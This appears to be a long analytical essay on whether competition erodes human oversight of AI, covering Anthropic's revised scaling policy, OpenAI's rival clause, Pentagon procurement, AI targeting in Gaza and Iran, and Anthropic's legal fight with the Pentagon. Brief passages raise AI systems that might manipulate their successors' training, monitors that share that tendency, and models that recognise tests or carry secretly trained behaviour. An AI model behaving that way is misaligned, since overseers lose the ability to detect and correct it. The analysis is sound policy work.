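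### Anthropic's promise to pause

An AI company's safety framework is its published policy on which safeguards its models need at each level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic published the first one in 2023 and that 11 other companies followed. In that first framework, Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. This was a human check on whole models rather than single actions, because people at the company had to be satisfied with the safeguards before work on a more dangerous model went ahead.

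Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason, arguing that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Futurism. The company conceded that no developer had yet faced this situation. Like the Pentagon a few weeks earlier, it changed a rule because of what it expected rivals to do.

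Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It had found its danger thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they were safe, but this did not show that they were dangerous either. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. The American government had also done less than the company had hoped. Finally, no company acting alone could meet the strictest security standard, which was meant to stop the most capable state hackers.

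Anthropic has given up its public promise to stop, but people at the company can still stop a model. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the decision to go ahead also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons stay in place whatever competitors do.

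In place of that promise, it made three commitments that depend on its rivals. The first two concern models that could automate AI research or speed it up dramatically:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
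- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The commitment to match careful competitors resembles the bargain between the two insurers, each of which keeps its check as long as the other does. But a single competitor that is careless, or that cannot prove it is careful, releases Anthropic from the commitment. If there were five careful competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of producing convincing evidence, all five would produce it 33% of the time. The commitment to use a clear lead for safety fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more risks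 as the runner-up gets closer.

The old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones, in a clause Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, but now starts with weaker ones that it will tighten if rivals are careful or far behind.

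Mowshowitz still calls the change a broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later came under pressure to back out. But Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how much progress there would be on policy and coordination by 2026, and that outsiders can verify more under the new commitments.

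Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. Their best argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy only partly fixes this flaw, because Anthropic still writes its own risk reports and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

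The latest version appears to be 3.4, from July 2026. Since February, Anthropic has added that it would strongly consider pausing even in situations its commitments do not cover, and has given the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But it now has to show completely unredacted risk reports to a minimum of only 200 employees, whereas it previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

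In November, nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed some of its work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model. They may be describing different decisions, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that the company had paused the general release of new models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model.

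The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster. Mowshowitz had promised to admit error in public if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. A six-week delay followed by a rise in the share price probably does not meet that standard.

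### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. OpenAI does not appear to have used it. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company says it will keep using and developing the older framework.

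These conditions are stricter than the critics' alarm might suggest, but small increases in risk can add up. Suppose one careless company's release creates a 10% chance of a disaster, and each other company that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Ten of these other companies would add five points, even though each could truthfully call its own contribution small.

A framework can also stay the same while the people who apply it lose influence. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that under competitive pressure, ethics reviewers may have less time and less power to escalate concerns even though their posts and procedures remain, which is nominal oversight at the company level. The evidence is weak. It comes from public documents and reports, and all four companies compete fiercely, so comparing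 them can't show how much of the problem competition causes.

### Reading 45 times as much code

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also reported that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading new code in 2024 would need 22.5 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same pace. One who spent only ten minutes would need 7.5 hours. Adding engineers would not reduce these times, because the figure is already an average per engineer. People at Anthropic must therefore spend far less time on each line than they did in 2024, unless they hardly read any code then.

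Engineers can have less time per line of code without having less time per decision. AI may write longer programs for the same task and many more tests, and an engineer can judge a change by its plan and test results. Users of Claude Code seem to do better with this kind of review than with approving individual commands. Engineers who no longer write much code also have more time to review it. If an engineer who used to spend one hour reviewing and five writing now spends all six reviewing, the time per line falls to about 13% of what it was, rather than the 2% it would be with one hour of review.

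Anthropic's main answer to the shortage of human attention is more automation. In its scaling policy, it sets a goal of recording all critical work on developing its AI and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This could catch much more than tired engineers would. But Anthropic also warns in the policy that AI systems used inside AI companies might one day manipulate how their successors are trained, and a monitoring system with the same tendency could miss this.

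The code figures come with no statement that rivals forced the change. Competition is a plausible motive, but a company with no rivals would also want engineers who produced 45 times as much. Anthropic also has a strong reason to guard against most coding errors, since a bad change to its systems hurts its own business first.

### Companies that ask for limits on everyone

As companies loosened their unilateral commitments, many of their staff and leaders asked for rules that would bind every company. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. It also warned that a slowdown by one developer could backfire, according to the Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international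 effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

The first result was a modest, voluntary agreement at the end of September on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the agreement as an instruction to press ahead and let companies police themselves.

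*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed binding legislation, including a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, which is between 16% and 23% of the wait it would accept if everyone had to do the same. The gap is a rough measure of how much competition affects the company's decision, though a first trial might be short for other reasons.

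The two insurers would likewise welcome a rule that bound them both. But it is much easier for a company to call for a rule than to obey one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies want rules that suit them and burden smaller rivals. That suspicion is reasonable for some rules, such as those requiring expensive paperwork, but less so for a compulsory wait, because the wait would apply first to whoever had the most powerful model.

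Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own recollection, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled staff are scarce. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the field to have this influence, which makes everyone else hurry too. Amodei concedes that leading the field accelerates it.

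Serving officers are much less free to sign public letters, so the lack of a similar letter from soldiers reveals little about what they think.

### The Pentagon's January strategy

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is the clearest case of an armed force citing competition as a reason to remove obstacles. It orders officials to clear "blockers" in areas such as testing and to weigh risks as if the country were at war. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

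The board cannot waive the operational trials that Congress requires for major weapons. The senior review of autonomous weapons is more vulnerable to a waiver because a Pentagon directive requires it, not a statute. The strategy affects oversight indirectly, by weakening testing. It does not abolish the senior review or require soldiers to approve targets faster.

The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. It could improve oversight by bringing together people who understand how autonomous weapons fail. It could also weaken oversight if its leaders are judged by how many autonomous systems they put into use.

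### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's use of two AI systems in Gaza has become the standard example of hurried approval. The Gospel recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender marked people as suspected members of armed groups. Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from an April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers. The officers were anonymous, but all had served in the war and had first-hand experience of the system.

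Israeli officers said that Lavender, the army's targeting software, had marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. That check could catch an error only when the software had marked a woman.

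The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to verify every target independently. The rule could have existed alongside the reported practice, in which case the oversight was nominal. But the two sides contradict each other about what the software did, and no independent investigator has published an examination of its records.

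If the officers are right, a shortage of time does not explain the twenty seconds very well. Checking 37,000 names for ten minutes each would have taken about 6,200 hours, or 15 to 16 days for fifty officers working eight-hour shifts. The war had already lasted six months when Abraham's report appeared. Delay could still have mattered for an individual strike, since a man at home in the evening may be gone by morning, but an officer could have checked his name days before.

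The officers described commanders who kept demanding more targets and accepted many civilian deaths. They did not blame a rival's technology, and Hamas had no comparable system for Israel to outpace. The army suffered little from its errors, which explains the commanders' behavior better than fear of a faster enemy does. If the officers' account is accurate, Gaza is strong evidence that an army at war may reduce a human check to almost nothing, but much weaker evidence that an AI arms race makes armies do so.

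### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek, the Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds, but this rate does not measure how long anyone spent considering each target.

The conclusion does not follow, because many people can work on different targets at the same time. The average working time per target is the reviewers' total hours divided by the number of targets. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an American army unit using Maven had matched the output of a targeting operation from the invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. If each person worked 12 hours and there were 1,000 targets, the average working time per target would be 24 hours with 2,000 people and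 about 14 minutes with 20.

Nobody has published how many people reviewed the Iranian targets. Planners may have studied many of the sites for months or years before the war. If so, the first day's pace would reflect how fast aircraft and missiles could reach them. Reviewers would still have needed time that day to check whether anything had changed.

One of the strikes hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, the company that makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

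The three suspected causes would call for different remedies. If the building's record was out of date, a reviewer with a whole day might have approved the strike as readily as one with a minute, unless somebody supplied a recent picture. If staff ignored a warning, the person who gave it lacked the authority to stop the strike or could not reach anyone who had it. More time would have been the obvious remedy only if reviewers accepted the software's recommendation because they were rushed. Until investigators publish who saw what, and when, Minab cannot count as proof that AI removed a human check. Nine months after the catastrophic error, the public can still learn little about it.

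### Where armed forces kept control

States have been most careful to keep people in control of nuclear launches. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though their countries were competing hard in AI.

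A simple calculation explains this caution. Suppose that one alarm in a thousand would lead an unsupervised system to launch by mistake, and that the enemy's retaliation would do $10 trillion of damage. An officer who caught half of those errors would prevent an average of $5 billion of damage per alarm. The delay for human review does little harm if a country has submarines that can strike back later, which is why Horowitz emphasizes a secure second strike.

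During the Cold War, the Soviet Union feared that an American attack would kill its leaders within minutes. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system for retaliation but rejected it. They instead built Perimeter, which would pass the decision to a few officers in a deep bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed. Perimeter also gave the leaders less reason to launch in a hurry, since retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

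Outsiders cannot fully inspect these promises and designs. A human decision to launch could also become a formality if software filtered all the information the person received. Stanislav Petrov could doubt the satellite alarm in 1983 partly because ground radar had not confirmed it.

Armies have sometimes added a check in the middle of a war. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded international forces in Afghanistan, sharply restricted air strikes on houses and villages. Some soldiers complained that the rules put them in danger. According to the United Nations, civilian deaths from air attacks fell from 359 in 2009 to 171 in 2010, even though fighting intensified. Other changes may have contributed, and the case did not involve AI. But it is an example of competition favouring restraint, because McChrystal argued that killing civilians was helping the Taliban to win.

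### China and Russia

There is much less evidence about the countries that American officials most often cite as a reason to hurry. China has told the United Nations that it supports human control of weapons, but its 2022 proposal defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that any weapon someone could switch off would fall outside the definition. In February 2026, about 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain endorsed principles for military AI that included human responsibility, but China and the United States did not.

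Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in 2024 and found many Chinese experts worried that military AI was unreliable. The Communist Party also has political reasons to want tight control of its forces, and a machine that starts a fight without orders would threaten that control. But a party that distrusts its officers' judgement might prefer software to giving junior commanders more freedom. Neither the articles nor the diplomatic papers show how long a Chinese officer would spend on a target.

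Russia's conduct in Ukraine is easier to observe. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, and even if the drone can choose targets, people may still pick most of them. If the claim is accurate, though, Russia has gone further than terminal guidance, in which an operator chooses the target and the drone only flies the last stretch by itself.

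American planners therefore have some evidence of Russian automation at the front but very little about Chinese practice. When they prepare for the worst, they may be competing with a China that is more hesitant to automate than they assume.

### Comparing like with like

The cases look like this when the same four questions are put to each:

| Case | Did the written rule change? | Did review time per decision fall? | Could a person still stop the action? | Was competition the stated reason? |
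|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Yes, it became weaker | Unknown | Yes | Yes, with other reasons |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Yes, it became more flexible | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Code at Anthropic | No known change | Per line, almost certainly | Probably | No |
| Pentagon strategy | Yes, on testing and waivers | Unknown | Yes, on paper | Yes |
| Lavender | Yes, according to officers; the army disputes their account | Yes, to about 20 seconds, according to officers | On paper | No |
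| Maven in Iran | No known change | Unknown | Officially, yes | No |
| Nuclear launch | Governments reaffirmed it | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Air strikes in Afghanistan | Yes, it became stricter | Probably not | Yes | Yes, as a reason for restraint |

Companies and the Pentagon cited competition when they wrote policies. Reports suggest that people lost the time to review targets in Gaza and code at Anthropic, but nobody in either case gave a rival's AI as the reason. The officers in Gaza spoke of demands for more targets, and software companies want more output whether or not they have a dangerous competitor. Competition may still have contributed indirectly, but the organisations that blame their rivals are not always those whose oversight has suffered most.

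Anthropic publishes an unusual amount about its own decisions, while the Israeli army's practices in Gaza became known because officers described them to a reporter during the war. Comparing the two sets a company's policy papers against some of the worst reported conduct of an army, so it would be unfair to conclude that companies are more careful. Comparing nuclear command with a careless start-up would be just as misleading in the other direction.

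Anthropic's February policy and the Pentagon's January strategy make a better comparison, because two large American organisations wrote them within weeks of each other, before the war with Iran, and both cited what rivals might do as a justification. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised more reports about its risks. The Pentagon had already cut its test office by more than half, and later removed that office's public reports. On this evidence, the Pentagon's record on oversight looks worse. However, Congress still requires it to test major weapons, whereas no comparable law forced Anthropic to keep its promise.

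Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. This was an easy case for the market to correct because customers notice bad service at once.

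The security company CrowdStrike is comparable to an army at war because it also faces an opponent and cannot wait. It sent frequent updates to its customers' computers so that they could recognise new attacks. Because attackers move fast, it sent these updates to everyone at once after an automated check. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update passed that check and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, too late to prevent the disruption.

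The Patriot batteries in Iraq had failed in a similar way, and in both cases the victims were people the organisation could not ignore. But CrowdStrike responded much faster, announcing within a week that it would release such updates in stages and give customers more say over when they received them. The task force on Patriot reported two years after the deaths.

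## When companies supply armed forces

The same AI model can write code for a bank and help an army choose targets, so a human check on it may depend on both the supplier and the army. The supplier trains the model, builds in safeguards and proposes the terms of the contract. The army decides who reviews the model's output, how long they have and whether they can refuse. Judging such a case requires applying the decision test to each organisation separately and then asking whether either can make the other keep the check.

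The army's test stays as it was. The supplier has to decide whether to make the check a condition of sale. Let B be what it gains by insisting, through its reputation, the loyalty of its staff and the lawsuits it avoids. Let K be what it loses if the buyer goes elsewhere, and p the chance that the buyer does. The supplier gains by insisting when:

B > p × K

A supplier with no close competitor might estimate a 10% chance of losing a $200 million contract if it insists on human oversight, which makes the expected cost of insisting $20 million. If several competitors offer similar models, the chance might be 90% and the expected cost $180 million.

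### The limits on Claude

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed four contracts of up to that size, one of them with Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how the military came to use Claude and on what terms. American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024.

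To protect the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains it to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, lacked much of this oversight even before any dispute began. Its monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene. Anthropic also cannot see what the military asks the model or shut the model down.

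Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions. The ban on autonomous warfare also did little to prevent nominal human oversight, since an analyst who approved a target in twenty seconds would apparently have satisfied it.

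### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

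Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

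The war with Iran had begun on 28 February. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude in the bombing, including to identify targets. The phase-out period allowed this, and Anthropic's own limits probably did too, as long as people approved the targets. Amodei later admitted that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab. If a supplier cannot find out whether its product contributed to a disaster, it cannot fix the fault and will not suffer much for it.

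### What each side feared

Anthropic argued to the buyer that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human approval, which in the terms of the test means that e was too high. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

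Pentagon officials argued that elected leaders should decide how to use lawful force, and that a company should have no veto. They also worried about delay. Michael recalled that Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use during an operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a research group aligned with Trump, defends the Pentagon, arguing that a vendor's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

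The objection to a phone call is strong because nobody can wait for a company's lawyers when a launcher is about to fire. The objection is weaker against a limit that both sides know in advance, since the army can plan around it or buy another model. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* also notes that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose. If so, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the disagreement was mainly over who gets to set them.

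In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that it could, because a deployed model does not change and the company has no access to it. The government then relied on a narrower fear, that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a model before delivery. This fear has some basis, because it is hard to test a model that may recognise the test. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

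### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and struck most of them down on 27 August. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

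An appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one on 25 September. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. At the hearing, a judge in the majority had worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk.

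On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged from three earlier cases that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The two sides do not appear to have settled.

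### Replacing a reluctant supplier

The Pentagon turned to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. OpenAI reached a deal for classified work on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "definitely rushed". By 1 May the Pentagon had signed with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, according to *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (Financial Radars, 2026). In September Michael said the move off Claude was about 90% complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier.

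The Pentagon's choice of suppliers is selection in Lewontin's sense, because suppliers offered different terms, contracts made those terms last, and the buyer kept the suppliers whose terms it liked. It is closer to artificial selection, such as dog breeding, than to natural selection, because the Pentagon chose compliance deliberately. A buyer with many options needs only one willing seller. If each supplier has a 90% chance of refusing to sell without a human check, a buyer with one possible supplier has a 10% chance of getting its way. With seven suppliers deciding independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 52%. Real companies watch one another, so once one has agreed, the others have less reason to refuse.

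The designation further increased what Anthropic could lose by refusing. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures took full effect. If a company that insists on a limit has a 90% chance of losing both a $200 million contract and another $2 billion, insisting costs it about $2 billion on average. Few companies value their reputation for caution that highly, and competitors could see what refusal might cost them too.

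OpenAI says its Pentagon contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it had rejected from Anthropic, and replacing Anthropic with OpenAI removed less oversight than it first appears. But the entire "System Oversight" section is hidden in the released contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the wording permits any use the government considers legal, and Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater". Amodei was criticising a competitor and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the full contract would be much better evidence than either account.

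The released papers include a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI maintains that it was a draft and that the Pentagon agreed to remove the phrase. If so, a supplier successfully resisted a demand in private. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but they don't include the companies' contracts for classified networks, so they are weak evidence that the companies agreed to no such terms.

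Michael had another reason for signing with several companies. He said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it, because that model might fall behind. Using several models is sensible purchasing, and it might even improve oversight if staff compared the models' answers and investigated disagreements. The January strategy also requires systems built from parts that the military can replace at "commercial velocity", without help from the main contractor. This makes it easier to drop a faulty model as well as a reluctant supplier.

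A supplier is harder to replace when it has something nobody else offers. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic was discussing its new Mythos model with the White House, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was already using it. A supplier with a large technical lead can insist on more. But Michael said that the leader changes every month, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that the government may compel an indispensable supplier instead of replacing it.

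### How three purchasing rules change the test

The Department of War's January strategy extends the Pentagon's demand of Anthropic to every supplier by giving officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts. This lowers S, the penalty for dropping a check, although here the penalty would fall on the army rather than on one commander. Under Anthropic's terms, an army that let Claude kill without human approval would have broken its contract and might have lost access to the model.

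That penalty was small if the supplier could not detect a violation. Suppose replacing the model would cost the army $50 million, a violation has a 1% chance of being discovered in a year, and the army carries out 10,000 strikes a year. The expected penalty is then $50 a strike, but it would have to be $3,250 for the hypothetical army to keep its check. This arithmetic may understate the limits' effect, because many officials obey a contract without calculating the odds of being caught. The Pentagon's determination to remove the limits suggests that it expected to be bound by them.

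"Lawful" is also a weak standard for autonomous weapons, since Directive 3000.09 does not ban them. Anthropic's usage policy covered applications for which Claude was "not ready", which was a warning about e from the people who knew the model best. Under the clause, the buyer no longer has to act on that warning.

The strategy makes deploying new models within 30 days of public release a "primary procurement criterion". This probably lowers e, since newer models usually make fewer mistakes, but it probably also lowers h, because reviewers have less time to learn which mistakes a new model makes. It also leaves the army less sure of both values. An army that paid for all the harm in the invented strike would need about 1,800 clean trials before it could safely drop its check. Testers can run thousands of automated prompts in a day, but realistic trials with operators are slow. At 15 a day,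 1,800 would take 120 days, and the next model might have arrived by then. If installation takes 10 of the 30 days, the testers have time for only 300 trials, which cannot rule out an error rate of 1%.

The rule's one benefit is that thirty days is long enough for the public to find many of a model's general faults first. But few of those users will test it on military tasks, such as telling a troop carrier from a bus.

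The strategy also bases future funding mainly on measures of use and "mission impact". This raises d, because a check that slows the system also reduces its use. Suppose a targeting programme receives $40 million a year in proportion to its use. If a human check halves its use to 10,000 decisions, the programme loses $20 million, or $2,000 for each remaining decision. In the earlier example of a strike on a building, the check was worth $1,800 and cost $150, including the delay. With the lost funding, it would cost $2,150, so the programme would drop it even though the enemy gains nothing from the delay.

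If the Pentagon subtracted errors from mission impact, the measure could instead favor keeping the check. A deduction of about $12,000 for each wrong strike would be enough if every wrong strike were discovered. If only one in 31 were, as in the earlier example, the deduction would have to be about $360,000. Measures of use can also mislead. One official, whom Vincent does not name, now refuses to look at any work that staff have not run through AI at least once. The official wants staff to learn the tools, but the rule would also raise the usage figures of a tool that helped nobody.

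### Staff, customers and borrowed tests

Employees have been the most successful at making suppliers hesitate. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the tension between staff and managers over Project Maven, a contract for Google to identify objects in images for the military. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against it, and the company let the contract lapse. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and Palantir's Maven system grew out of it.

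In 2025 Google also dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, a year after OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses. In 2026 some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both companies still sold their models to the Pentagon for classified work.

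The evidence suggests that customers feared the government. More than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic what the designation might mean for them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which was trying to prove that the designation had harmed it and had no reason to mention any customers it gained by its stand. Even so, it shows that a powerful buyer can worry a supplier's other customers, which puts more pressure on the supplier to relax its limits.

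Lawsuits are unlikely to put much pressure on suppliers. Amodei's emails about Claude's unreliability might help Anthropic use the *Boyle* defence, which requires a contractor to have disclosed the dangers it knew about. A supplier that warned the buyer and sold the model anyway may therefore have little to fear from a mistaken strike, especially if secrecy hides which model the army used.

The Pentagon tests some AI models much as companies do. Before it approves a new Claude model, it runs its own evaluations, giving the model realistic prompts and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not supervise these evaluations, so they are more independent than most of a company's own tests. The 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI also require the suppliers to forecast the risks of their own products and to join the Pentagon in simulated exercises.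 Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that relying on these forecasts creates a conflict of interest. The Pentagon should still want the forecasts, because suppliers know things about their models that it doesn't, but it needs its own experts to challenge them.

The strategy calls for constant field experiments with feedback "within days not years", a riskier practice taken from software companies. This works well for a program whose users complain when it fails, but field reports are much less likely to reveal wrongful deaths, as with the weapons tested in Ukraine.

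A legal duty would be harder to replace than a supplier. If Congress adopted the Senate committee's requirement that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, "any lawful use" would no longer cover weapons without such control, whichever company supplied the model.
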